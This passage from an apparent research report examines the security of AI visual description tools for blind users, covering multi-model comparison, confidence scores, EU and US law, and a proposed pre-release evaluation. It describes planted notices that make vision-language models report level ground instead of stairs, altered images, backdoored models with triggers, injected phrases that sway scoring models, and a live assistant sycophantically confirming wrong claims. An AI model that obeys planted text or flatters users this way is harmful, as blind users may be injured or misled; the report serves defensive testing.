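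The 60% figure is an assumption, and measured rates of transfer between models vary widely. Assuming that ordinary errors are independent is optimistic, because three of the four models that captioned the cropped pack of Sprite Zero called it Pepsi. Two apps can also run on the same company's model, so the second may add very little.

When two tools disagree, the user learns that something is wrong, but not which tool to believe. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room with two apps, and one described a clock where the other described a hat.

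### Showing users where descriptions differ

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that compares image descriptions for the user. It prompts GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the same picture three times each. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into separate claims and groups the ones about the same thing. The user can then hear a merged description, which might call a table top "marble or glass or wood", or a short summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they disagree and which details came from only one model.

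Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it on nine pictures. For each picture, they heard a single description, a plain list of all nine descriptions, or the merged description with the summary. They had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

| What participants received | Claims reported per picture | False or speculative claims correctly reported | Claims wrongly reported as false or speculative | Average reliability rating, out of 7 |
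|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. Leaving out matters of opinion, the share of reports that were correct also rose from 78% to 88%, so participants weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. Fourteen of the 15 preferred variations to a single description.

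A user's chance of catching a particular error probably improves by less than 4.9 times. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so there were more for participants to find. The study doesn't report how many they missed. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult pictures that were likely to make the models disagree.

The main security weakness is that users learn to look for disagreement between descriptions. With the merged version, such differences prompted 112 of the 118 reports. One participant said she "feels pretty secure" about claims on which all the models agreed. An attack that fooled all three models would put its false claim among these trusted claims. If all nine descriptions left out an allergy warning, the summary would give no sign that it was missing.

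Participants also distrusted claims that appeared in only one or two descriptions. One flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because some models had left it out. This habit could be dangerous when someone has planted a misleading sign. In the smart-glasses tests, text that often misled GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 about stairs never misled Gemini 3 Flash. If two models described level ground and one described stairs, a user who trusted the majority would reject the correct description. A tool should therefore treat even one report of a hazard as a reason to stop and check, rather than follow the majority. Agreement between repeated answers from the same model deserves particular caution, since the runs can easily share the same fault.

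Comparing descriptions also takes time. Most participants found the plain list too long to remember after hearing it, and some found the merged description overwhelming. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with live video, because users may not have time to hear the differences read out. They suggest using a different tone of voice for doubtful claims, but haven't tested it.

Letting users explore an image may also make them more sceptical of AI errors. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier research on ImageExplorer, a system for exploring the parts of an image by touch. Blind participants were more sceptical when they used it than when they only read captions. AI still labels the parts, so an attack could affect those labels too.

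### Stated uncertainty and refusals

A tool could give a confidence score with each answer. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study disagreed about whether they would want this. One liked the idea, because hearing that the software had read a document with only 80% accuracy would be a cue to find a human reader. Another was too busy to listen to explanations. A third doubted that the score could mean much, because the software has no correct copy of the document to check its reading against.

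The third participant's objection is especially strong during an attack. A confidence score usually measures how strongly the model favours its answer, so a clear but false sign can produce a high score for a wrong answer. Judging a description by how cautiously it is worded can mislead users in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' study, a participant judged the description of a chart to be very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart had among the most factual errors in the study.

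*Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes separate scores for the quality of a model's explanations, to help users judge whether to trust its answers. The researchers tested the scores with paid online workers and warn that users might rely too much on the scores. They call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

A tool can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Hong and Kacorri's app answered "Don't know" if its confidence in the best label was below 0.4, or if its confidence was spread too evenly over the 15 labels. This happened at least once in about eight of each participant's 30 trials. Participants responded sensibly, most often by turning the object to show another side, even though none had expertise in machine learning. The names the app did give were still wrong about a quarter of the time, because a threshold can't filter out wrong labels that have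 high confidence scores.

Refusals also have a downside, as when VisionPal declined to read legible letters. A useful refusal would identify what is missing, such as the last digit of a dose, and what might help. If a tool refuses too often, users may well switch to one that always answers.

### Naming the source and improving the picture

If a tool attributes a claim to a notice, the user can feel for the notice or ask a passer-by whether it looks official. This helps against planted text but not against an altered photograph or a poisoned model, because the tool would then present the false claim as its own description of the scene.

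The source also has to be described in a way that makes sense to someone who can't see it. In *Trying to Piece It Together*, Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked blind people which details would help them find mistakes in software that hides private objects in photographs. Most found colour, size and distance of little use and preferred object names, distinctive text or logos, and nearby things they could compare with their knowledge of the room. By the same reasoning, "a paper notice on the lift door" would be easier to check than "white text in the upper left of the image".

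Camera guidance helps users check whether the picture shows the right thing. Alharbi and colleagues' participants found Seeing AI's guidance frustrating because it named the visible edges of a document without indicating which way or how far to move the phone. In the Maryland study, Be My AI gave general advice, such as improving the light, when the problem was often that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame. Sending more pictures resolved 66% of cases where the needed information was missing or unreadable. Spoken directions like Guided Vision's "pan right" should make it easier to take a usable picture, although the Maryland study predates that mode.

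Better framing of photographs would help a tool read both genuine signs and signs planted by an attacker, but it might also make attacks easier to notice. If the tool confirms that the whole label is sharp and in view, a user who gets a strange answer has less reason to blame the photograph and more reason to ask someone else.

### Handing over to a person

A trusted sighted person is the strongest check on most of these attacks. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues calls a human volunteer when an AI tool behaves oddly with a document or money. Be My AI's instructions, reproduced in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), require the model to suggest calling a volunteer if it isn't sure its answer is correct.

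That rule works only when the model's confidence is low, and a successful attack may keep it high. A product could also offer help from a person when the stakes are high, such as whenever a user asks about a medicine dose or an allergen, however confident the model is. Users would tire of too many offers, so developers would need to find out which ones they accept.

Blind users are reluctant to use human help for everything because it can expose private information. A volunteer who reads a bank letter learns the user's name, address and balance, and a video call may show the inside of the user's home. One participant in a study by Alharbi and colleagues asked his or her father exactly where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that an app could read the amount due without capturing the account number. The participant could then read later bills alone, because the amount was always in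 the same place.

Users also value independence, and most of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to review their photographs themselves. Only three of the 12 asked sighted people nearby for help, and one used a remote service. Having to ask a stranger about every price or label would take away much of the independence these tools offer. Human help can also be slow or cost money, and a volunteer may lack the training to describe a complicated form well.

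It also matters who checks the description. In a shop, the nearest sighted person may be the seller, who has a reason to mislead the customer. A remote volunteer has no stake in the sale but can judge only what the camera shows. To check a disputed expiry date, the app could send the volunteer a close-up of the date instead of the whole photograph and conversation. That would protect some privacy, provided the software crops the right part of the picture, and the volunteer could ask for a wider view if the close-up wasn't enough.

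## What laws, standards and developers' own documents require

Blind users' own checks often miss a believable planted error, so much depends on what the maker tests before release. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States appears to require makers to test visual description tools against planted signs, altered pictures or poisoned data. Broader EU duties on product safety and liability apply, but the EU rule that best fits these attacks takes effect later and probably won't cover most of these tools.

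### The EU rule on robustness

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. That wording covers poisoned captions, backdoored downloads and altered pictures, and seems broad enough to cover planted signs. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

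Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum score and specifies no test. The Commission only has to encourage others to develop benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

High-risk status would also help an app maker that depends on a closed model. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An app maker whose system is not high-risk has to negotiate for that access without the support of this rule.

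### Whether a visual description tool is high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because its use is listed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies by the product route if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

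Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. A maker of smart glasses that tells users not to rely on them for navigation has a good argument that it does not intend this, even if the glasses fail to mention a staircase. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also excludes systems that only provide "user assistance" from this part of the definition.

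The disclaimer alone doesn't decide whether a system is a safety component, because a system also counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's draft treats false negatives, other wrong outputs and late responses as possible failures, though the danger has to be more than theoretical. A missed staircase could therefore qualify, but purely financial loss, such as from a false price, doesn't count.

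The glasses would probably still fail the second condition. They are radio equipment, and according to the draft, a manufacturer can assess the safety of radio equipment without an outside body. Under the July amendment, outside assessments required only for reasons such as radio interference also don't count. So the glasses could endanger a user and still not be high-risk. This is an inference from the legal texts, because the draft's examples for this route don't include assistive technology.

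Medical-device law could also make a tool high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers products that the manufacturer intends to compensate for a disability, and Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* confirms that it is among the product laws listed in the Act. Glasses sold specifically to replace lost sight might qualify, but a general assistant with a camera probably wouldn't. However, most software that doesn't inform diagnosis or treatment, or monitor the body, falls in the regulation's lowest risk class, where makers normally assess their own products. A description tool in that class would again not be high-risk. A maker that advertised its tool for reading medicine doses might find the lowest class harder to justify.

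Inferring emotions from faces may be the more likely way for an assistive tool to be classified as high-risk. Hanuschock and Silverman report that some respondents in the AFB survey used AI to identify people's moods or emotions in photographs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies inferring emotions from faces as a high-risk use, but not merely observing a smile. Its examples of high-risk use include a watch that reports the wearer's mood, even if nobody else receives the result. A tool intended to tell a blind user that a friend looks annoyed might therefore be subject to Article 15, even though a tool that describes stairs is not.

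Both conclusions could change. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidelines as a draft, gives the postponed dates, and mentions an exception for listed systems that don't pose a significant risk.

### EU duties in force and still to come

The table shows the main EU rules that could affect these tools.

| Rule | Start date | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Makers of consumer products must consider risks to disabled users |
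| AI Act, most capable general models | 2 August 2025 | Model suppliers must carry out adversarial testing for large-scale risks |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Injured users can claim for defective software |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Article 15 may cover tools that infer emotions |
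| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Products need secure design and updates |
| AI Act, high-risk regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Article 15 covers products that need outside assessment |

A high-risk system already on the market before the AI Act's requirements start to apply to it normally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the duties that start on 2 December 2026 as new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate content. None of these duties requires the content to be accurate.

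Suppliers of general models that pose "systemic" risks, such as serious harm on a large scale, must test them adversarially. This is the existing duty closest to the testing a description tool needs, but a supplier could probably meet it without testing whether a printed notice can make the model leave a flight of stairs out of its description.

The General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to consider the needs of vulnerable consumers, including disabled people, and, where relevant to the product, protection against malicious third parties who could make it unsafe. Makers choose which tests to run. The regulation applies more clearly to glasses than to an app sold without a device.

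The Product Liability Directive applies once harm has occurred. It treats software as a product and lets a court consider the specific needs of the intended users when deciding whether the product was defective. If a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the maker remains liable to the injured person. A blind user hurt on stairs after a tool treated a planted sign as genuine might have a claim, but a user whose only loss was buying the wrong product would not. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and takes effect through national laws.

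### What the Cyber Resilience Act would add

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for "products with digital elements", a category broad enough to include apps and smart glasses. According to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), products must reach the market without known vulnerabilities that an adversary could exploit under practical conditions. Makers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates.

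It is unsettled whether a model's reliance on printed text counts as a vulnerability. The definition includes any "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover it. But a maker can't fix it the way it would fix a faulty password check, because the tool uses the same ability to read genuine signs. If regulators accept the broad reading, published attacks on the model inside a product could become known vulnerabilities that the product's maker has to address.

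Meeting these rules wouldn't prove that a tool's descriptions are reliable. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act (Springlex, *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024). It still has to meet the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. Products regulated as medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act and have their own information-security requirements.

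### The United States

US law seems to impose no general duty to test a visual description app for security before release. Whether medical-device law applies depends on the product's intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an "electronic vision aid" as a device that turns visual images into sounds or tactile signals for people with impaired vision. Some description glasses might fit this definition, but the FDA places these aids in its lowest risk class and generally exempts them from premarket notification.

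Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to include cybersecurity information in certain applications for premarket review. A maker exempt from submitting an application doesn't have to provide this information, but general manufacturing and safety duties can still apply if its product is a medical device.

Consumer-protection law mostly applies to a maker's claims and conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2025 it required accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims about its AI product for making websites accessible. A maker that falsely promised reliable hazard warnings could face similar action. The FTC would have less to challenge if the maker promised little and warned users prominently, even if its tool were easy to mislead.

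### What the attack catalogues offer a tester

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle. A tester can use it to check that a test plan covers poisoning, false signs, delayed answers and false answers. The taxonomy is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to test for the attacks it lists.

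MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, is more useful for working out how an attack would unfold. It organises attackers' techniques by purpose and includes access through the physical environment, which covers attacks that use a sign or a patch. The security organisation OWASP publishes a shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Standard Intelligence's *AI-specific threats* gives what appears to be the older version, which includes prompt injection, poisoned training data, denial of service and supply-chain vulnerabilities.

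These catalogues classify what an attacker does to a system and don't treat the user's inability to see the input as a separate factor. A planted notice counts as the same technique whether or not the person holding the phone can see the stairs, but the risk is very different. An evaluator who used the catalogues as a checklist could record every false answer without measuring how many a blind user would believe.

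The older OWASP list comes closest to covering this problem with its entry on "overreliance", which the 2025 edition covers under misinformation. The usual remedy is to check important answers against another source. Blind users often turn to the tool because they have no other source, so a tester can't assume the user will do this.

### What developers say they tested

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety report from September 2023, describes the first large trial of a VLM in Be My Eyes. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI between March and early August 2023, and the group had grown to 16,000 by September. Testers found that the model could make basic errors with misleading confidence, such as telling one of them about an item that wasn't on the menu.

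OpenAI also tested attacks on GPT-4V, including instructions placed inside pictures to get past the model's refusals. Those tests measured whether the model would produce content it was supposed to withhold. They didn't measure whether false text could make it misdescribe a room to a blind person. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, includes tests of prompt injection through browsing and connected tools, and of harmful requests that combine text and images. These security tests are useful, but they don't measure the risk of misdescription either.

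Google reports testing Guided Vision with people who would use it. Besides the work with Aira's testers, Digital Matters lists trials with blind and low-vision communities in India, Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia, Japan and other countries. That range should expose ordinary problems that a test in one country would miss. But the number and location of testers don't show how often the mode was wrong or whether anyone tried to mislead it.

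Microsoft's launch announcement for Seeing AI and Meta's article about its wearables mainly explain features. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Be My Eyes do not appear to have published attack success rates for their visual description tools, though they may have measured them privately.

### Whether warnings are enough

Developers' warnings are clearest about medicines and movement. In 2023, Be My Eyes told testers not to use Be My AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street, and said that AI should never replace a white cane or a guide dog. Together, the current warnings from Be My Eyes and Google cover similar uses.

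There is a reasonable case for relying on such warnings, because blind adults can decide which risks to accept, and blocking every dangerous use would take away information they want. People can also change their behaviour when they learn of an error. The AFB respondent whose AI read out instructions to chew tablets when shown a tube of skin medicine decided to stop using AI for these tasks and always confirm with a person.

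But people sometimes use a tool for a discouraged task because the alternative doesn't work for them. Another AFB respondent used AI on tax forms because the forms weren't accessible to a screen reader. Respondents also asked for navigation features, the use that Google warns against. A few comments can't show how common this is, but they are a reason not to assume that a warning stops people.

Product descriptions can also weaken safety warnings. Google presents Guided Vision as a way to read nutrition labels and appliance dials and to explore unfamiliar rooms. A user doing any of these may soon need to know about an allergen, a hot hob or a step. Someone who follows the warning about navigation can still be hurt after asking for an overview of a room.

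A warning also doesn't identify which answer is false. If a planted notice makes a tool wrongly report that the floor is level, the user has only a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, which applies equally to correct answers. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive similarly state that warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. Warnings are worth having, but they are a poor reason to skip security tests of uses the maker can foresee.

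### The AFB's recommendations

The AFB proposes both warning users and changing the tools. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend telling users what a model can do, so that they don't rely on it too much for transport safety or medical information. They also call for more accurate descriptions, better camera guidance by sound or touch, and paying disabled people to help design and test the tools. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating and monitoring AI in high-impact areas, and calls for government rules on fairness, privacy, security and accessibility.

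Neither set of recommendations specifically asks for adversarial testing. One survey respondent proposed something close to a public audit, but for captions. Developers would test captions on people with different ways of speaking, publish the results, and disqualify models that performed unequally until their makers retrained them.

Some of the privacy recommendations would affect security. Excluding sensitive conversations from training data by default would remove one possible route for poisoning. Processing pictures on the user's own device would protect private letters but could give an attacker a copy of the model to study, so developers would need to test for white-box attacks.

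Hanuschock and Silverman also recommend against censoring visual descriptions without the user's consent. A security filter that silently removes suspicious text would go against this recommendation, even if the text was an attack.

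## What a security evaluation before release should cover

No published standard explains how to test a visual description tool against planted text, altered pictures and poisoned models, so developers have to assemble their own tests. Published studies cover only parts of the problem. The tests described here use methods from those studies where possible, and the remaining steps are proposals.

### Testing the product as well as the model

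The most convenient test sends stored photographs directly to the VLM and records its replies. It can cover thousands of cases overnight, but it skips the camera, the software that selects and compresses frames, the developer's instructions, any filters and the speech output. Each of these can weaken or strengthen an attack.

Some failures appear only in the finished product. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of real-time assistants, Zhipu replied in English in only 77% of the English tests and sometimes switched to Chinese. Users also reported that traffic noise or a jacket rubbing against the phone kept the assistants from understanding them.

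In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight blind or visually impaired people used ChatGPT's live video mode to examine objects and find their way around. The assistant sometimes asked them to check things by eye, even after they had explained that they couldn't see. It also tended to agree with them, and sometimes confirmed things that were wrong. A security test should therefore include leading questions, some of them paired with a notice that makes the same claim, which nobody seems to have tested. For example, a user could ask "The way is clear, isn't it?" in front of a notice that says it is.

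Developers can still screen attacks on the model alone, which takes less work, as Li and colleagues did before printing their planted texts. But they should base the release decision on results from the finished product, obtained by pointing the real device at a real scene and recording what the user hears.

### Which combinations to test first

The table pairs tasks with attack routes. Its rows run from the most to the least serious likely harm, and its columns from the attack that needs the fewest resources to the one that needs the most. This ranking is a proposal based on how the attacks work, since there are no recorded attacks on blind users.

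| Task | Text in view: paper and a place to put it | Altered image file: an open model and a way to send the file | Video and delay: control of the file, or a patch computed on the model | Poisoned model: a way into the training data or the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road crossings | Notice makes the tool report a safe crossing | Doesn't apply to a live camera | Vehicle appears between frames, or warning comes late | Tool names the wrong signal colour |
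| Stairs | Notice makes the tool report level ground | Doesn't apply to a live camera | Step appears between frames, or warning comes late | Tool leaves out stairs when a trigger is in view |
| Medicine | Sticker makes the tool give a false dose | Product photograph loses its warning | Tool skips a step in an instruction video | Tool names one drug as another |
| Documents | Added line makes the tool leave out a clause | Scanned contract hides a clause | Low priority | Tool leaves out one type of clause |
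| Received images | Text in the picture misstates what it shows | Tool describes a different subject | Tool leaves out a short clip | Trigger in the picture changes the description |
| Money | Text beside a price makes the tool give another price | Altered bill shows a different total | Low priority | Tool names one banknote as another |

A developer with little time should first test planted text at crossings, on stairs and on medicine packets, because the harm is serious and the attacker needs almost nothing. The harm from an image sent to the user depends on what it shows, so a photograph of a medicine packet belongs with the medicine tests.

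The evaluation has to include crossings and stairs, even though makers tell users not to rely on the tool there, because it has to cover what people actually do. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues observed participants asking Be My AI where things were, despite the product's terms, and a participant in a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used the research app VisionPal to check a crossing light.

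An evaluation should test each task separately and report a result for each, rather than sample questions by how often people ask them. About 66% of VisionPal uses took place in living spaces and only 10% in transit settings, so a random sample of everyday questions would contain few of the situations in which a false answer could injure someone.

### What to measure

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues developed a scheme that testers can use to score answers. They first decided whether the photograph contained enough evidence to answer the question. If it did, they classed the answer as correct, partially correct, partially incorrect, incorrect, abstained, no response or ignored. An answer that gives the right dose but the wrong timing counts as partially incorrect, which is a more useful result for a tester than a pass or fail.

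Walking directions need finer scoring. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) rates direction, distance and safety on separate five-point scales. An answer loses safety points if it tells the user to "watch" or "see" something.

For each task, a developer would then report these measures:

- Accuracy without attack is the share of answerable questions that the tool answers correctly when nobody has interfered.
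- Attack success rate needs a baseline beside it, which is how often the tool gives the same answer in the same scenes without the attack.
- False assurance is the share of scenes containing a hazard in which the tool tells the user that the way is safe.
- Omission rate is the share of scenes whose description contains an omission.
- Delay is the time between the camera capturing a scene and the user hearing the relevant words.
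- Loss of usefulness is the share of harmless, answerable questions for which a defence makes the tool refuse, or leave out information that it would otherwise have given.

All of these describe the tool's output. Whether an error reaches the user unchecked also depends on the user, so the most important measure combines the two:

U = P(wrong) × P(unnoticed | wrong)

U is the share of all answers that contain an undetected error. It is the product of P(wrong), the chance of a misleading output, and P(unnoticed | wrong), the chance that the user doesn't notice the error before acting on it. In Hong and Kacorri's study, the app was wrong in about 24% of trials and participants missed about 51% of its errors, so U was 0.24 × 0.51, or about 12%. This matches the number of wrong names participants accepted, which averaged 3.67 in 30 trials.

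Developers have to calculate U, the share of items the tool misreads without the user noticing, for each task before averaging. Suppose a tool misreads 40% of menus and users miss 10% of those errors, while it misreads 2% of doses and users miss all of those errors. U is 4% for menus and 2% for doses, or 3% on average if both tasks are equally common. Multiplying the average error rate (21%) by the average share missed (55%) would wrongly give nearly 12%.

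### One question with and without an attack

Suppose users at the top of a staircase ask whether the way ahead is clear. Assume that when no notice is in view, the tool wrongly says yes 5% of the time, and that 40% of users who hear this don't find the step with a cane or by other means before acting. U is then 0.05 × 0.40, so 2% of users who ask are wrongly told yes and don't find the step before acting.

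Someone then puts up a notice claiming that the floor is level. The example takes its share of wrong answers from GPT-4o's results on smart-glasses photographs, which were 62% without Li and colleagues' filter and 12% with it. No study has measured how many users would miss such an error, so the table uses two assumptions. One keeps the share of users who miss it at 40%, and the other raises it to 70% because a confident answer might make some people check less carefully.

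| Condition | Wrong answers | Undetected errors per 1,000 questions if users miss 40% | Undetected errors per 1,000 questions if users miss 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 5% | 20 | Not applicable |
| Planted notice | 62% | 248 | 434 |
| Planted notice, with filter | 12% | 48 | 84 |

The filter removes about four-fifths of the undetected errors the notice causes, but users are still two to four times as likely to be misled as on a staircase without a notice. The result also depends heavily on how many errors users miss, which only a trial with blind people can measure.

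Such notices are probably rare, so they would barely change U averaged over all staircases. Developers should therefore report results with an attack separately from results without one.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a tool fails in a share p of cases like the ones in the test. The chance that n independent trials include no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

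p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Most of the physical attack success rates in *Devil in the Lens*, Li and colleagues' smart-glasses study, are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 trials per rate. With so few trials, a rate of zero, such as Gemini 3 Flash's for false assurance about stairs, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The high rates are also imprecise, and GPT-4o's 16 failures in 26 trials give a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 78%.

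Results for smaller subgroups are even less certain. When Li and colleagues varied where the text appeared in the scene, most rates were multiples of 1/14, which suggests 14 photographs per position. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero in three of the four positions, but with 14 photographs, each zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

Paredes La Torre's mock-shop experiment is a better example of how to report results. Paredes La Torre gave a 95% interval for every rate, and with 630 trials per condition, the intervals extended at most 3.9 percentage points on either side of the result.

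The rule of three assumes independent trials, and ten photographs of one staircase are not independent. A common correction is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of photographs per scene, and ρ runs from 0, if results within a scene are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With 300 photographs of 30 staircases and ρ at 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 55 independent trials. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. Photographing more staircases would help far more than taking more photographs of the same ones.

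A statistical limit also covers only the kinds of attack tested. An attacker can look for text or a viewpoint that the developer never tried, so even passing 3,000 trials doesn't prove that a tool is safe.

### Signs, pictures and attackers who know the defences

Li and colleagues tested four distances, two viewing angles, two light levels and four positions for the text. Testing every combination would take 64 photographs per scene, so their set of just over 200 could not have covered every combination in all six scenarios. Text at the top right misled Qwen3-VL-235B in 79% of photographs, compared with 52% for text at the top left.

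A release test could start with the same four conditions and add movement, as in real use. The tester would wear the glasses and walk towards the hazard from five metres away, which gives the tool many chances to read the notice. Some of the pictures should come from blind photographers, who may cut off the notice or the stairs when framing the shot.

The evaluation should include three versions of each scene: one with no notice, one with a genuine, useful notice, and one with a notice planted by an attacker. The version with no notice gives the ordinary error rate, and the version with the genuine notice shows whether a defence has made the tool worse at reading signs. This comparison is a proposal rather than standard practice, since published attack studies often leave out the genuine notice.

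The evaluation should also use planted texts that are likely to work. In Li and colleagues' digital tests, the texts that scored best in screening worked better on every model than lower-scoring texts from the same pool. If a developer writes a few obvious notices and they fail, that is little evidence that the system would resist a patient attacker.

To test a defence, the developer should explain it to the people attacking it. The attackers could have a fixed number of attempts, such as 200, to find texts that get past the filter. The developer would then test those texts on staircases the attackers had never seen, and publish the number of attempts with the result. For altered image files, the attackers should use several open vision encoders and a published method newer than the defence. The files should also pass through the app's own resizing and compression.

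### Events between frames and late answers

A developer knows how often the app captures a frame, so they can time test events to fall between frames. Starting an event at random times measures how often the tool would miss it in normal use. If the event starts just after a frame is captured, the test shows whether another part of the product, such as a separate obstacle detector, detects an event that the VLM never received.

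To measure delay, a developer can line up two recordings like those Zhang and colleagues made, one of the phone's screen and one of the user from a second camera. Developers should report the slowest 5% of answers and the share of warnings that came too late for the user to stop, as well as the average delay, because an average can hide dangerous delays. If 95 answers take 2 seconds and five take 10 seconds, the average is only 2.4 seconds, but for one answer in 20, the user has walked about 10 metres before hearing it.

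Both tests should include a covered lens and inputs meant to cause long answers. When the lens is covered, a useful result would be a quick warning that the camera is blocked.

### Suppliers and training data

Tests of the finished product are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so developers also need evidence about where the model came from. The checks below are proposals.

An app maker that uses a closed model can ask the supplier for the exact model version, notice before any change, and the results of tests on planted text and altered images. It can also ask whether users' photographs or corrections enter the training data. If the supplier won't answer, the app maker should record which questions remain unanswered and not assume the answers would be favorable.

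A developer who trains or adapts a model can also check hashes, keep provenance records and examine the training examples for every safety-critical object. Another test is to photograph those objects with and without possible triggers, such as white canes and guide-dog harnesses, and compare the model's answers. A consistent difference would justify searching for a backdoor, though ordinary bias in the training data could also cause it.

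### Who scores the answers

Thousands of answers are too many for a small team to read, so developers will want another model to score them. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well this works for assistive answers. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to insert known failures into correct answers about video clips, then tested whether seven VLMs could identify them. The 12 types of failure included omitted evidence, unsafe advice and failing to ask for clarification.

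GPT-5.4 did best, but it identified the failure in only 52.6% of answers that contained one, even though it could name two types per answer. When an answer contained two failures, it found both 20.6% of the time. Models may notice that an answer is wrong more often than these figures show, because the test measured whether they could name the type of failure. But omitted evidence was among the hardest types for the best models to identify, and omissions are also among the hardest errors for a blind user to notice.

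Automatic scorers can also favour their own answers. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2% of cases. A developer shouldn't use the same model both to write descriptions and to score them.

Planted text might also affect the scoring if a model does it, because the scorer will read the attacker's words whenever a description tool quotes a planted notice. Zhao and colleagues added short phrases to flawed answers, instructing the scoring model to select them. The five open models chose the answer with the phrase in 34–60% of cases, and the two closed models did so in 8–9%. This effect has not been tested with real notices.

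As a workable compromise, people could score every answer about crossings, stairs and medicine, along with a random sample of the rest. Before the test, they would list what each description must mention, then score omissions against that list. The random sample would also show how often the automatic scorer is wrong.

### Trials with blind participants

Only tests with blind and low-vision users can show how many errors they notice. Asking these users whether an answer was accurate isn't enough. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) reports that blind raters' judgements of correctness didn't match the answers' actual correctness.

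Hong and Kacorri's grocery task offers a better method because it compared participants' judgements with the app's actual errors. A security trial could use the same procedure with three kinds of answer in random order: correct ones, ordinary errors, and errors caused by planted text or altered pictures. It should also include omissions, which the grocery task didn't test. Any medicine packets used in the trial should be empty.

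The trial needs more participants than most studies in this field have had. Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants found 49% of errors on average, but their results varied so much that the 95% interval around that average runs from roughly 29% to 69%. With similar variation, narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side would take about 40 participants.

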